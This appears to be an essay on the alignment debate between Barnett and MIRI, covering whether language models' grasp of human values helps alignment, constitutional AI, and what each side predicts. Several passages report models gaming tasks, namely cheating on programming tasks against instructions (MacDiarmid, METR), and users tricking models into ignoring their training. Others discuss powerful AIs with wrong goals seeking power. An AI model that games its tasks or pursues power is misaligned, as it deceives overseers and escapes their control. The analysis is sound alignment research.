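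In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But in his view they had predicted two separate difficulties: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4 had greatly reduced the first difficulty, because developers could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and get a sensible answer.

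Barnett distinguishes this from an AI that merely understands human values, since such an AI might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgements in a form that people can read and another program can use. It also generally does what users mean, even when their literal words would allow something else. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human welfare, or that alignment is easy.

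Barnett's historical evidence is fairly strong. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett suspects that people at MIRI expected AI to master language too late for it to help with alignment. In 2010, Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

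Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences. They don't know how to put anything there reliably, and complicated things are harder than simple ones. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, useful parts that wouldn't solve the main problem.

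Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, but he said they had never based their case on AI being bad at it. The wishing machine in the story is bad at language, but even one that conversed well would need the right goals.

In another exchange, which came closer to settling what they disagreed about, someone summarised Barnett's view as the claim that people now have a very short description of human values, "ask GPT what's good". A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks telephones solved part of alignment. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the AI that makes the decision and can use everything that AI knows. But the critic was right that a description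 of good outcomes has no effect until somebody connects it to what the AI pursues.

Soares also doubted that GPT-4's answers were the right description. A model can know whom to call when a woman goes into labour and the car has a flat tyre without knowing which futures would still be good after a superintelligence had optimised for them. Another participant thought that by "human values" Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would want if they knew much more and had thought much longer. For example, most people in 1700 would have said that women shouldn't vote, and a model that had learned from their writing would probably have agreed. A model that judges as well as an average person is a great achievement under Barnett's definition but falls well short under MIRI's.

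Barnett later admitted that he had worded his essay carelessly, and restated its main point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its extreme, and that current language models usually don't do that. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on what anyone meant in 2007. It is still compatible with the cheating that METR found, where models knew what the user wanted and didn't do it.

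The quarrel about history affects how much anyone should learn from the models' good behaviour. Suppose current models had a 95 per cent chance of mostly doing what users mean if the optimists' theory was right, and an 80 per cent chance if MIRI's was. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now think the optimists' theory about 54 per cent likely. If the chance under MIRI's theory had been only 30 per cent, that figure would be 76 per cent. Barnett in effect holds that the earlier texts implied something like the 30 per cent, and MIRI's defenders deny it.

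### Using the model's understanding in training

Developers have since found a way to connect what a model has learned to how it behaves, at least partly. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human examples and ratings to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. GPT-3 had learned more, but nobody had trained it to use that knowledge to follow instructions.

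Later that year Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, which needs far fewer human ratings. Developers write a list of principles in ordinary English and rely on the model's own reading of them. First, the model answers a request that invites a harmful reply, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better. The developers train a scoring model on these judgements and use its scores as a reward. The original experiments still used human ratings for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

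Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and one of the model's principles is to respect people's privacy. The model's first answer might explain how to install spying software. Its criticism of that answer would be that the partner hasn't agreed to this, and its new answer might suggest talking to the partner instead. Nobody has to define privacy, because the model has learned from people's writing what they mean by it.

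This comes close to the plan that Loosemore's defender proposed in 2013. It also weakens Bensinger's objection about the order of events. He assumed that designers would have to fix the target before the AI could understand them. But a language model already understands a great deal after its first stage of training, when developers can still change its behaviour and it is too weak to stop them.

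His other objection still applies, because the method rewards answers that a model judges to follow the principles, and a system can learn to produce them without adopting the principles as its goal. The judge can also make consistent mistakes. If it treated long lists of warnings as a sign of concern for safety, training would produce more warnings, and a second judge trained on the same writing might make the same mistake. Developers can read and correct the principles, which is an advantage over thousands of separate ratings, but they can't read the goal the system has learned.

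In the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave more widely. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This also suggests that a model's understanding can influence what it learns from training. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like a dishonest character, while one that cheats with permission doesn't. If so, developers can sometimes improve a target by changing what the training appears to mean, even when the model's behaviour during training stays the same.

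The 2026 essay that calls alignment proven tractable relies heavily on methods like these. It divides the problem into choosing values, getting them into the system, making sure nothing erases them, and making sure they lead to acceptable results in many situations over a long time. It claims the most progress on the second part, which Bostrom in 2014 considered worthy of a generation's best mathematicians. Before that progress, researchers could hardly study whether values last or generalise, because they had no way of giving a system complex values.

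The essay says that tractable doesn't mean solved. Users can still trick models into ignoring their training, and models sometimes fail without any tricks. Current models also start most conversations afresh, so their values only have to last a short time. "Proven" is still too strong a word if it refers to the target itself. The evidence proves that developers can use plain language to change how a model behaves in a wide range of situations, which few people expected in 2014. That behaviour is some evidence about the model's target, but the two sides dispute how much.

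### What each side expects

Both sides expect models to keep getting better at describing what people want. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and he asked his critics to name something in moral judgement that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares replied that he wouldn't expect the next models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent the idea of having a superintelligence work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

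They differ more about what happens when an AI becomes powerful. Soares agrees that an AI could in principle find the right target by consulting people's judgement. But he expects the result to depend heavily on whether the AI consults careful people or a model's imitation of them, because small flaws in the imitation's reasoning would grow into large differences in its conclusions. He also estimates that choosing something worth optimising is less than a fifth of the whole problem. On that estimate, most of the work would remain even if language models had done that part perfectly.

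The 2026 essay predicts that models will keep roughly human motives as long as developers train them mainly on human language, and will become less human as developers optimise them for other things. This prediction is useful because developers have been doing more of that optimisation, for instance by rewarding models for finishing long programming tasks. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse at respecting limits, although it was better at finishing tasks. This fits the prediction, but one model is weak evidence.

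In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also expects less harm from AIs that do end up with the wrong target. He thinks they will probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, and that people may well gain from this. Trade often benefits both sides, but this prediction depends on AIs continuing to find it more useful than force. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's account of a much more powerful AI would expect that to change.

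One participant who shared MIRI's view said he would change his mind if he saw language models that nobody could trick into ignoring their training, without extra filters on their inputs or outputs. He accepted that current models already care about people's preferences in some sense. But he wanted evidence that powerful ones would have no competing aims, would apply what they had learned correctly in new situations, and would hold up under much stronger optimisation.

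Carlsmith is between the two sides. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives could still turn down chances to take power. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with AIs smarter than people. If developers have to rely on it with early generations, he thinks they should aim to stop doing so as quickly as possible.
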